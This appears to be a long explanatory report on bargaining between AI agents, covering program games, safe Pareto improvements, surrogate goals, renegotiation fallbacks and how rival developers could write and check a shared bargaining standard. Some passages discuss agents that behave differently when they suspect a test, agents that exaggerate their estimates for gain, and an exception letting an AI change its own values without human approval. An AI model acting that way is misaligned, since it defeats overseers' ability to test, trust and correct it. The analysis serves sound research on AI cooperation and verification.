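Agents that disagree about what is fair may still avoid the worst outcomes. When a utilitarian Agent 1 meets an egalitarian Agent 2 in the contract game, both companies get nothing, although both would prefer either draft. Their developers could arrange a better fallback for failed negotiations without settling which draft should have been chosen. Much of the work on such arrangements builds on the theory of programs that can read each other's source code.

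### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each party submits a computer program instead of an action. The program takes the other party's code as input and returns an action in the underlying game, so each party can make its commitment depend on the other's.

In 1984, the economist Preston McAfee described a program for a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In Clifton's version of the game, two players who both submit this program lose 1 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched loses at least 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the program game, though not of the ordinary one-shot game.

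The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed the approach further in 2004. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) mentions his result as one of several folk theorems for games with commitments. In such games, players can sustain a wide range of payoffs, as they can in repeated games.

These programs compare text, so a difference of one character breaks cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, developers could agree on one text, since neither would mind which. In the contract game, the choice would matter to them because one text leads to Draft B and another to Draft S.

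The ability to read code can even encourage rigid demands, as DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) show in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Their example is about two AI assistants scheduling a meeting, but the same can happen in the contract game. Suppose Developer 1 expects its rival to submit a program that gives in to any program that always signs B, but otherwise signs S. Developer 1's best choice is then a program that always signs B. If Developer 2 has the mirror-image expectation, it submits a program that always signs S, and both developers get nothing. This is a subjective equilibrium because each developer chose the best program given its beliefs, even though those beliefs were wrong.

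### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Write p for the pair of programs that the developers would otherwise submit, f(p) for the changed pair, and Uᵢ for developer i's payoff. The change f is a safe Pareto improvement if

Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every developer i and every possible p, and if some developer does strictly better for at least one p.

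The idea comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). In the paper's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. Each country is better off armed whatever the other does, so by default both send their armies. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries go to war.

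The countries could instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home, but to treat two conflicting demands as if they were as bad as a war. The payoffs would then be:

| | Default payoffs | Payoffs the commissions act on | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
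| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands would have led to war, the countries now get 1 each. Otherwise, nothing changes. Neither country has to predict what the commissions will do or agree with the other on who deserves the desert. But each must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because an armed rival could take the desert from an unarmed country.

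Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option if another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and units. Oesterheld has since pointed out a gap in the argument, which the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses in its current research agenda. The new instructions are better than letting the commissions play the original game, but they may not be the best instructions the countries could give.

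The same reasoning could also help people who design negotiations for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies it to comparing mechanisms that have several equilibria. A designer can sometimes tell that one mechanism is better than another without knowing which equilibrium the participants will reach in either.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is something a developer makes its agent care about so that others will threaten that thing instead of what the developer cares about. Take the earlier example in which a threatener demands 2 units of value and threatens to do 10 units of harm. Suppose the target's developer trains its agent to treat deleting a certain blank file as 10 units of harm too. If the agent gives in equally often to either threat, and deleting the file is easier for the threatener than doing real damage, the threatener is better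 off threatening the file and has no reason to change its demand. But when the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the developer loses only a blank file.

A surrogate goal makes failed threats less harmful but doesn't prevent extortion, because the developer still loses out whenever its agent gives in. The threatener must also believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate. To compensate the threatener for the risk that this belief is wrong, the developer can make the agent care slightly more about the surrogate than about the original goal.

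A surrogate goal may require only one side to change its agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe another one-sided improvement, in which two robots choose projects and share a resource. By default, Robot 1 tries to steal from the resource and Robot 2 guards it, which slows both down. Robot 1's owner can commit it not to steal and have it value each combination of projects as if the stealing and guarding still took place. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard, and the robots should choose the same projects as before without being slowed down.

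### Improvements that outsiders can check

These arrangements work only if the other side can verify what an agent has been instructed to value. That is hard when the decision-maker is a person or a neural network. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore looks for improvements based on promises that an observer can check afterwards from the parties' actions. A court could enforce such promises, and a party that broke them would damage its reputation.

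The main tool is a token game. The parties first commit to a plan that turns each possible pair of labels into real actions. Each party then writes a label on a piece of paper, and they reveal the labels and carry out the plan.

In one example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both do, they fight and get −10 each. Neither country would by default claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but a plan that includes such claims can produce a higher total payoff. By using lotteries over these extra options, the countries can turn every payoff v into 0.6v + 2. Joint control then gives each country 3.2, a one-sided victory gives the winner 5 and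 the loser 2, and a clash gives each −4 instead of −10. (The paper's table lists −5.5 for a clash, which doesn't fit its formula.) Because the plan only rescales the payoffs, the countries' incentives stay the same, and they should choose the options that correspond to what they would have done without it.

Plans of this kind can't improve the contract game. Both drafts are Pareto-optimal, so a safe improvement has to leave their payoffs unchanged. If a rescaling leaves two of a party's payoffs unchanged, it leaves the third unchanged too, so a mismatch still gives both parties nothing.

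If the companies can also pay each other, the results in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper imply that an improvement exists. In the best version, the payoffs are (4, 1) for two B labels, (3, 2) for two S labels, and (2, 0) for a mismatch. Only the first company gains, so the second has no particular reason to take part.

Both companies can gain by involving an outside investor. They commit to signing Draft B whatever labels their agents choose, which yields a total of 5. They then divide this so that each company gets what it would have earned from the agents' labels, and the investor gets the rest. The investor's share is 0 after two B labels, 1 after two S labels and 5 after a mismatch. If the agents play the third equilibrium, in which they mismatch five times in nine, the investor's expected share is 3. If the investor pays 3 in advance, the companies can take 1.5 each, which raises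 their expected payoffs from 4/3 and 2/3 to about 2.83 and 2.17. But the investor profits from mismatches, so the scheme is safe only if the investor can't influence the agents.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often improvements exist, using 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods did. They also tended to give players more to disagree about, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

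### Renegotiating after a failed deal

The main difficulty with safe Pareto improvements is that there are usually several, and the parties may prefer different ones. If each insists on its favourite, they get no improvement. For example, two countries could replace a war with a lottery for the disputed territory. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a case in which one country accepts only a lottery that matches its chance of winning the war, while the other insists on even odds.

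DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem with programs that renegotiate. Such a program contains a default program, which is whatever the developer would otherwise have submitted, and a proposal for what to do if the defaults fail. It works as follows:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, run the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do together.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, do what the defaults would have done.

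A developer seems to lose nothing by adding this routine. If the proposals match, both sides are at least as well off as before, and if they don't, the defaults apply. This holds as long as no rival punishes a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that developers are certain no rival will do so, and that they add the routine whenever it doesn't lower their expected payoff.

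The proposals still have to match, so in a more flexible version each program names a set of acceptable improvements. A selection function then picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap between the two sets. Each program can also make its set depend on the other program. Otherwise, a developer that added a modest compromise in order to reach agreement with a stubborn rival might end up with that compromise against a rival that would have accepted something better for the developer.

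### The guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, developers would choose programs that give each of them at least its lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal outcome. Following the economist Matthew Rabin, they call this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the contract game, the Pareto-optimal outcomes run from (2, 2) to (4, 1). The first company's lowest payoff in this range is 2 and the second's is 1, so each company is guaranteed what it would have gotten by giving in completely.

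The agents can reach (2, 1) by using a random signal that both can see to sign Draft B a third of the time, Draft S a third of the time and nothing the rest of the time. Rigid agents from incompatible training pairs could earn at most (2, 1) from each other, and possibly far less, whereas these agents can secure at least that much.

To see why developers would accept this floor, suppose that the defaults fail and lead to (0, 0). Developer 1 adds to its agent's set every outcome from (2, 1) to (4, 1), all of which give the second company exactly 1. Developer 2 adds the outcomes from (2, 1) to (2, 2), which give the first company exactly 2. If neither adds anything else, the sets overlap only at (2, 1). If Agent 2 instead accepts any improvement on (0, 0), the overlap is Agent 1's whole set, and the selection function picks (4, 1). Developer 1 therefore secures the floor without giving up its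 chance of the best outcome.

If Developer 1 also added the coin toss, worth (3, 1.5), Developer 2 would have a reason to make its agent reject (4, 1) and wait for the better offer. The original additions don't create this problem, because none of them gives the second company more than it would get by conceding Draft B.

The proof requires three conditions. Programs that never renegotiate must respond to a renegotiating program as they would to its default. Each developer must be certain that if it adds the outcomes described above to its set, the only change in its rival's set will be the addition of some of those outcomes. Under the selection function, adding outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the current choice must never leave anyone worse off. Given these conditions, a developer's expected payoff doesn't fall when it extends its set, whatever else it believes about its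 rival. But its expected payoff may not rise either, so the argument also requires that developers include extra outcomes whenever doing so doesn't lower their expected payoff.

The programs can't guarantee more than this minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this in the 2024 version of the paper, even for programs that renegotiate over many rounds and have to improve the outcome a little in each. If a developer thinks its rival will probably end up offering nearly everything, its best plan is to make tiny concessions and wait for that offer. If both developers do this, they finish barely above (2, 1).

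### When a safety net encourages higher demands

A fallback also makes holding out less risky. Suppose each developer can have its agent settle for the coin toss, worth (3, 1.5), or insist on its favourite draft. If a failed demand leaves the companies with nothing, insisting is worthwhile only if the other agent will give in more than 75% of the time. The threshold is the same for both developers, since the first risks 3 to get 4 and the second risks 1.5 to get 2. If a failed demand leads to (2, 1), the threshold falls to 50%. Two developers that each put the chance at 60% would choose the coin toss without the fallback but insist with it, leaving their companies with (2, 1) instead of (3, 1.5).

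The improvement in this example is safe for any given pair of programs, but developers who know it is available choose different programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. In its agenda, the Center also says that the program behind the theorem needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites rivals to bargain harder. The proposed fix is to offer the fallback only to rivals that don't demand more because of it. The Center says this seems straightforward but has not been confirmed.

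It is also unclear what "because of it" should mean. An agent has participation independence if it would have made the same demands had the other side refused to renegotiate. It has foreknowledge independence if it would have made the same demands had it known in advance that the other side would refuse. In the example above, both agents could insist on their favourite drafts whether or not the other side renegotiates, and so have participation independence. But neither developer would have chosen such an agent had it known there would be no fallback. Only foreknowledge independence would rule out such agents, but it is harder to check because it depends on why a developer chose its agent's demands.

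### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and recognise whether the other renegotiates. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave weaker versions of these assumptions to future work. Since nobody can read a neural network's commitments directly, DiGiovanni suggests that developers could put an agent's ordinary commitments and its renegotiation routine in separate parts of the software around the model. The other side might then be able to check the routine without understanding the whole network. It would still need to know what the agent would have done by default, or it couldn't tell whether the fallback had raised the agent's demands.

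The theorem also assumes complete information, meaning the agents know each other's payoffs and possible strategies. Macé and colleagues expect that conditional disclosure could extend the result to agents with private information.

The value of the guarantee depends on how bad conflict is. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 10, every split is Pareto-optimal, including those that give one side nothing. The guaranteed minimum is therefore 0 for each side, which is worse than the 4.5 and 3.5 they expect from a fight. The guarantee helps only when a fight would be worse than complete surrender, as nuclear war probably would be.

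The remaining assumption is that developers choose their programs independently and without earlier commitments. DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining drops this assumption by adding a phase before the negotiation. During this phase, each agent can commit to a constraint, such as never accepting less than half, or delegate later decisions to a successor. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. An agent might close a channel to show that the other's early demands can't influence it, but if both do so, each may commit without seeing what the other has done.

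The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource. It takes time to verify a commitment, so each may discover the other's only after making its own. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the demands clash, but a rival that knew of the promise could exploit it. Whether the clash ends in disaster then depends on whether the commitments left room to renegotiate. According to the agenda, unpublished work suggests that the core of the theorem doesn't require simultaneous commitments, but this needs more careful checking.

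### How developers could lose the option

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement. Its agenda focuses on cases where they don't because somebody has either removed the incentive or made such improvements impossible.

With surrogate goals, the order of commitments can affect the incentive to keep demands moderate. An agent that already has a surrogate goal when it sets its demands stands to lose if others carry out their threats, so it has a reason to moderate those demands. If its developer fixes the demands first and adds the surrogate goal afterwards, whoever set the demands may have expected to lose nothing, and rivals could reasonably refuse to take part.

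A well-meant safety rule could block an improvement. Suppose a developer prohibits its AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed the people who could approve a change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody can consult a human, and argues that this would add little risk of misalignment. But the developer would have to trust the system to judge correctly whether a human was available and whether the new goal was harmless.

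The organisation plans to test whether current models make mistakes that could rule out safe Pareto improvements. It will check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, and whether they suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one is clearly advisable. It will also look for misunderstandings of the concept, faulty reasoning about other parties' incentives, and overconfidence on questions that experts still dispute. It plans to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. It will also check whether models do better with explanatory material in their prompts.

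These evaluations are still only planned. According to the agenda, clear failures may be rare, results from current models may not apply to later ones, and training models to avoid such failures could backfire, for instance by making them delay commitments that would have supported an improvement. The organisation also plans to write an accessible case for AI companies to keep the option open, and possibly a checklist of practices that could close it.

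### What a standard would still have to settle

Even if the fallback works, its payoffs of (2, 1) give each company only two thirds of what it would get from the coin toss. A common selection rule such as Nash's would give the first company 1 more than the fallback and the second 0.5 more. But if a mismatch left each company with -100, the fallback would make them 102 and 101 better off, while the selection rule would still add only 1 and 0.5. A standard for the most dangerous conflicts could therefore prevent most of the damage without settling what is fair.

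Developers would still need their agents to recognise each other's renegotiation routines, describe the payoffs in the same way, and follow the same random signal and selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that developers have no reason to repeat their original dispute when choosing the function, because whatever outcome they would reach under one function, they can also reach under another by changing the sets their agents accept. If both sets contain only the coin toss, for example, every function selects it. Choosing a function is therefore a pure coordination problem, like choosing a programming language.

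Limits on demands are harder to agree on. Each developer benefits if its rival sets demands as though there were no fallback, but may gain by demanding more itself. A standard without a selection rule would therefore need a way to check that the fallback hadn't led the agents to demand more.

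## What a bargaining standard could contain and how compliance could be checked

A bargaining standard has to consist of things developers can write down and act on. Torges gives four examples in an appendix: a welfare function for the agents to maximise jointly, a procedure for high-stakes negotiations, common instructions for the people who rate agents during training, and written guidelines for the agents themselves. He also mentions shared training environments and a ready-made bargaining module.

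| What developers would share | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Welfare function, with rules for detecting and punishing departures | In training, through the reward |
| Procedure for high-stakes negotiations | After release, once a dispute is serious enough |
| Instructions for human raters | In training, through the raters' approval |
| Guidelines in ordinary language | In training or after release, through text the model reads |
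| Training environment or tournament | In training, or as a test before release |
| Bargaining module | When developers build the system, then in every negotiation |

### Why developers cannot simply enter a rule

Developers can't directly edit a trained model's prior or selection rule, as a programmer could edit the value of a rook in an old-fashioned chess engine. The model is a network with millions or billions of parameters, θ, which determine the probability π_θ(a | h) that the agent takes action a after history h. Training adjusts θ to increase the reward, and whatever serves as the agent's prior or selection rule is implicit in the result. Torges therefore expects developers to coordinate on the reward, the learning environment, or limits on the kinds of behaviour an agent can learn. Watching the agent may not reveal its prior, because different beliefs and motives can produce the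 same behaviour, as in Clifton's ultimatum game.

Developers can choose the reward, but they can easily choose one that doesn't match the rule they intend. Suppose two developers want their agents to follow Nash's rule in the contract game, so they reward both agents after each round with the product of that round's payoffs. Draft B gives a reward of 4 × 1 = 4 and Draft S gives 2 × 2 = 4, so the agents have no reason to prefer either draft to the other, or a coin toss between them to both. But Nash's rule multiplies expected payoffs, so it favors the coin toss, which gives 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. To reward the agents according to Nash's rule, the developers would have to multiply the agents' average payoffs over many rounds.

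Even with a correct reward, one pair of agents may learn that heads means Draft B, while another pair learns that it means Draft S. Both pairs follow Nash's rule perfectly, but an agent from one pair will mismatch with an agent from the other in every round. A standard would therefore have to specify what heads and tails mean, as well as the rule.

### How the shared items could fail

A welfare function needs rules for punishment, because otherwise a partner could ignore it without consequence. But agents make mistakes, so these rules can also punish honest partners. Suppose the standard requires agents to punish a partner that departs from the plan at least twice in ten rounds. An honest partner that departs by mistake in 5% of rounds would be punished in about 9% of ten-round stretches. Raising the threshold to three departures cuts this to about 1%, but lets a cheat depart twice in every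 stretch without being punished.

Torges's example of a procedure for high-stakes negotiations is collaborative game specification, in which agents combine their models of the dispute. Developers would have to decide when the procedure starts as well as how it works. If the threshold is $100 million and one agent values the dispute at $120 million while the other values it at $80 million, only the first will think the procedure applies. Letting either agent start the procedure solves this, but an agent could then overstate the stakes of a small dispute whenever it expected to benefit from the procedure.

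Instructions for raters are closer to what developers already do, since many language models learn partly from people's judgements of their answers. If a manual only told raters to approve "fair" offers, each company's raters would apply their own ideas of fairness. The manual would need worked cases, such as whether to approve an agent that signs Draft B, and whether the answer changes when that agent is the one that gains. It should also cover both proposing a deal and choosing from a list, because GPT-4o and Claude favoured equality more consistently in Hosseini and Khanna's study when they chose from a list. Raters would still be judging exercises in which nobody loses anything if the talks fail.

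Written guidelines are the easiest item to change and probably the least reliable, because models in the same study followed instructions about fairness inconsistently.

In a shared training environment, agents from several companies would meet during training or in a tournament before release. This would expose the mismatch over heads and tails. But if each developer trains its agent only to raise its own payoff, the agent may also learn how far it can push its partners, and the developer can study its rivals' weaknesses. Torges also suggests requiring tests of each new system against existing ones in a sealed environment. Later developers would then adapt to whoever came first. In the contract game, if the first developer releases an agent that always signs Draft B, the second does best if its agent signs Draft B too, so the companies get 4 and 1. Torges warns that this could encourage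 a race to release first.

A bargaining module might spread without any agreement if a third party built one that worked well enough for every developer to adopt it. The module would apply the same rule everywhere, but each agent's model would still estimate what the drafts are worth. If Agent 2's model estimates that Draft B is worth 1.4 to Agent 2 and Agent 1's model estimates that it is worth 1, Agent 2's copy of the module selects Draft B while Agent 1's copy tosses the coin, and the two copies select different drafts half the time. A flaw in a common module would also affect both sides of a negotiation at once.

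### Standards for messages and standards for choices

Engineers have been writing standards for communication between agents since the 1990s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an industry body founded in 1996, defined 22 types of message, including calls for proposals, proposals, acceptances and rejections. It also standardised whole exchanges, including a version of the contract net in which one agent announces a task, others reply with an offer or a refusal before a deadline, and the first agent accepts or rejects each offer. Two agents that follow this protocol will understand each other's offers, but the protocol doesn't determine which offer to accept.

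FIPA also tried to define what the messages mean. An agent that informs another of something is supposed to believe it, but an outsider who reads the messages can check only their form, not what the agent believes. Any standard that requires agents to report honestly has the same problem.

The newer protocols for language-model agents divide the work in a similar way. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects a model to tools and data. A server lists the tools it offers and the inputs they take, and the model's application calls them. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, lets an agent publish a card describing its skills, accept a task from another agent and report on progress. The agents don't have to reveal how they work internally. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, lets a buyer authorize an agent to spend by signing a digital mandate. The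 mandate can approve one specific purchase or set conditions, such as a maximum price, for an agent that shops on its own.

As first published, none of the three protocols includes a rule for valuing a deal or choosing among acceptable deals. The payments protocol comes closest, because a maximum price in its mandate rules out some deals. But if a buyer will pay up to $500 and a seller will accept as little as $300, every price in between satisfies both, and the mandate doesn't determine which one the agents should choose.

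A message standard can still influence who gets what. In the dispute over a prize of 10 where the two sides expect 4.5 and 3.5 from a fight, if the protocol gives Agent A the final offer, A can offer B just over 3.5 and keep nearly 6.5. If B makes the final offer, A gets little more than 4.5. Developers who agree on the order of messages would therefore also be dividing the surplus of 2, perhaps without realizing it. Auction protocols have more influence because they determine the winner once the bids are in, though each agent still decides what to bid.

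### What developers already publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and a choice standard could become a clause in each. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised its document on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

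These values help an agent work out what its own user wants. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the new version in which a model comparing job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets the person correct it. An agent negotiating for this person would have a better idea of which offers to prefer. It still wouldn't know how much salary to give up for the employer to consider the deal fair too, and none of the five values ranks one mutually beneficial deal above another.

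Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) discusses negotiation more directly. It considers a case in which Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that represents someone else. It says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing its interests. Claude doesn't have to follow other agents' instructions, should be courteous to those that are courteous in return, and may treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be adversarial. This guidance covers conduct during the talks, so an agent could follow it and sign either Draft B or Draft S.

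Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and similar inputs as information rather than commands. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. A rival's agent therefore can't win a negotiation by ordering the other side to accept. But neither agent can adopt a common procedure just because the other asks it to, so its own side has to authorize this beforehand.

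A bargaining clause's rank in such a document would matter as much as its wording. OpenAI ranks instructions in five levels. At the top are root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation. Below them are system rules that only OpenAI can change, instructions from companies that build products on the model, instructions from users, and guidelines that context alone can override. If the clause were at one of the lower levels, a customer could override it by telling the agent to hold out for more. Customers couldn't override a root-level clause, but OpenAI says it reserves that level for rules it considers necessary for all its customers.

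Companies can also move a rule between levels. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version, but notes that OpenAI moved the control of side effects from root to user level, where users can override it. A standard would have to specify each rule's level and what happens when rules conflict. Under the 2025 version, a model facing two conflicting root-level principles should default to inaction, which in a negotiation with a deadline would leave the parties at the disagreement point.

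OpenAI might be reluctant to include a welfare function at all. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* objects to training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging morality very broadly. Choosing between equality and the highest total welfare on behalf of millions of users would invite the same objection.

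Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing rules, partly because training even a narrow behaviour can change a model's wider character. A model trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this didn't help them, might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. A rigid bargaining rule could have similar side effects. But Anthropic also says clear rules make the most sense when errors would do so much harm that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. High-stakes bargaining plausibly meets all three conditions, so Anthropic's reasoning allows for a narrow rule there.

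Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A bargaining standard written only into such documents could therefore miss some of the agents it was meant for. Rivals could easily copy a clause, since OpenAI released its 2025 Spec, and Anthropic its constitution, for anyone to use without permission, but the same words might not produce the same behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

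### A dispute under a five-clause standard

Suppose several developers adopted the following standard for commercial claims:

1. Either agent may invoke the standard if it estimates that going to trial would cost the two parties at least $1 million together.
2. Each agent submits a sealed estimate of the claimant's chance of winning, along with its own side's trial costs. The agents average the two estimates. If these differ by more than 0.3, a neutral expert supplies the figure instead.
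3. The agents count only money, take a trial as the disagreement point, and select the settlement that maximises the product of the two gains.
4. If either side refuses the settlement, the dispute goes to arbitration instead of trial.
5. Each agent keeps a signed record of its messages and of the information behind its estimate.

A manufacturer claims $8 million from a carrier for ruined cargo. A trial would cost the manufacturer $1 million and the carrier $0.6 million. The manufacturer's agent estimates that the manufacturer has a 0.75 chance of winning, so it expects a trial to bring in $5 million after costs. The carrier's agent estimates that chance at 0.5, so it expects to lose $4.6 million, including costs. Given these estimates, no settlement would seem better than a trial to both agents.

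The trial costs total $1.6 million, so clause 1 applies. Under clause 2, the average chance is 0.625, so the expected award is $5 million. On this shared model, after costs, the manufacturer would get $4 million from a trial and the carrier would lose $5.6 million. Clause 3 selects the midpoint, $4.8 million, which leaves each side $0.8 million better off than a trial would.

The agents still have discretion over the estimates. If the manufacturer's agent reports 0.8 instead of 0.75, the settlement rises to $5 million. If it reports 0.85, the gap between the reports exceeds 0.3 and the expert steps in. The cutoff limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. Because the reports are sealed, neither agent knows exactly how far it can exaggerate without bringing in the expert.

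Clause 3 counts only money. Suppose the carrier would also pay $1 million to avoid a public verdict. Counting this would raise its loss from a trial to $6.6 million and the settlement to $5.3 million, so the carrier prefers to leave it out. In a dispute over territory or security, agents would find it harder to set non-monetary concerns aside, and somebody would have to decide how to measure them.

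The manufacturer may also have told its agent never to accept less than $5 million. The agent can then sign for $4.8 million only if its developer placed the standard above customers' instructions.

Clause 4 can also tempt both sides to reject a settlement. Suppose arbitration costs each side $0.1 million and the arbitrator would decide as a court would. On its original estimate, the manufacturer expects $5.9 million from arbitration, and the carrier expects to lose only $4.1 million. Both would rather arbitrate than settle for $4.8 million, so clauses 2 and 3 may achieve little unless the developers have bound their agents to accept the settlement. This hardly matters here, because arbitration costs the two sides $0.2 million in total, while a trial would have cost them $1.6 million. But two governments in a military standoff might have no arbitrator whose ruling both would obey.

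### Behavioural tests

Torges expects an agreement on compatible features to need little enforcement, because a developer that departs from it causes mismatches that hurt its own agent too. This is true of the convention about heads and tails, but not of the estimates in clause 2, where a small exaggeration benefits whoever makes it as long as nobody notices.

The easiest check is to give the agent a test case and see what it does. OpenAI describes such tests on its alignment blog. Each has a short conversation built around one clause of OpenAI's Model Spec, and a written standard that a second model uses to grade the response. In one example, the company running the service has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three, so a response with more than one haiku fails.

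A bargaining test needs games in which the selection rules lead to different choices. In a symmetric game, an agent that accepts the fair coin toss could be following any of them. Testers could design better tests from the axioms of bargaining theory. For example, they could present the contract game twice, the second time with Agent 2's payoffs doubled, so that the drafts give (4, 2) and (2, 4). An agent that follows Nash's rule chooses the fair toss both times. An egalitarian agent switches from Draft S to the toss. A utilitarian agent chooses Draft B the first time but is indifferent between the drafts the second time, since both then total 6. Swapping the agents' roles would show whether an agent applies its rule only when the rule favours it.

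Exaggeration takes more cases to detect. Suppose an agent's honest estimates scatter around the true odds with a standard deviation of 0.1. A tester who knows the true odds would need about 25 disputes to have an 80% chance of catching a constant exaggeration of 0.05, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest agent. The tester can set the true odds in a simulation, but nobody may ever know them for a real dispute that happens only once.

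Rare failures are even harder to test for. If an agent passes n independent tests in a row, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 negotiations takes about 30,000 passes in a row. If the grading model wrongly fails 1% of good responses, people would have to review about 300 false alarms. The calculation also assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the real ones, which is doubtful for a type of crisis that hasn't happened yet.

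An agent may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's October 2026 Spec partly addresses this. According to thezvi, it includes a root-level rule that requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. Testers would still have to check whether a model follows that rule, and they couldn't use a crisis involving real weapons as a test case.

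### Inspecting code and weights

Inspectors could read an ordinary software module line by line and confirm that it averages the reports, applies the right formula and goes to arbitration after a refusal, including at stakes that no test has covered. If the module is simple enough, they could prove that it does so for every possible input. The proof wouldn't show that the neural network gives the module correct numbers or always calls it when it should.

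The network's weights, meaning its learned parameters, are much harder to interpret. An inspector could use a digital fingerprint of them to confirm that the deployed model is the one that passed the tests. With access to the weights, inspectors could also run copies in thousands of scenarios and look for internal signals that distinguish a test from a real case. Such a signal would be a warning, but failing to find one wouldn't show that the agent keeps to the standard in a war scare, because its behaviour could depend on a combination of circumstances that nobody tried.

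Rivals are unlikely to give each other this access because it could reveal trade secrets and an agent's bargaining limits. If the carrier learned that the manufacturer's agent would accept anything above $4 million, it would have little reason to offer $4.8 million.

### Third-party audits

An outside auditor could examine both systems in confidence and run them against each other on cases that neither developer had seen. It could also check whether the developers keep commitments about their own conduct, which conversations with the model can't reveal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec includes such commitments, among them the company's intention to optimise responses for users' benefit and its promise never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. A bargaining standard would contain similar commitments, and an auditor would need the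 reward code, the raters' manual, the training records and the instructions that customers gave their agents to check them.

Such records can show that a developer trained its agent on the agreed cases and didn't later train it to exaggerate, but not what the agent learned from those cases about a crisis unlike any of them. Clause 5 would help an auditor reconstruct a real negotiation that went wrong. Developers could use the findings to correct the standard after a failed cargo settlement, but the findings would come too late if the failed negotiation had led to a war.

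Audits also go out of date, since a new model may cooperate much less than its predecessor, as Affonso found. A developer that replaces or retrains its model would need a new fingerprint and a new round of tests, including tests against rival agents that have changed since the last audit.

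## Whether rival developers would agree on a standard

Developers' interests can conflict over which standard to choose. Suppose Developer 1 knows that its agents will usually have Agent 1's role in deals like the contract game. It gains most from a utilitarian standard, which gives Agent 1's company 4 and the other company 1. Developer 2 gains most from an egalitarian standard, which gives each company 2. If each developer builds its preferred standard into its agents, both companies get nothing, so the developers face the same game as their agents.

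### Choosing a rule for choosing a rule

The developers could try to settle the matter neutrally, such as by tossing a coin between the two standards. Developer 1 would then expect a payoff of 3 and Developer 2 a payoff of 1.5, which is also the outcome Nash's rule selects. Developer 1 could reply that the coin should favour the utilitarian standard three to one because that standard creates more total value, which would change the expected payoffs to 3.5 and 1.25. Asking an expert or polling customers would also give each standard some chance of winning, and developers who could estimate those chances would know whom the procedure favoured.

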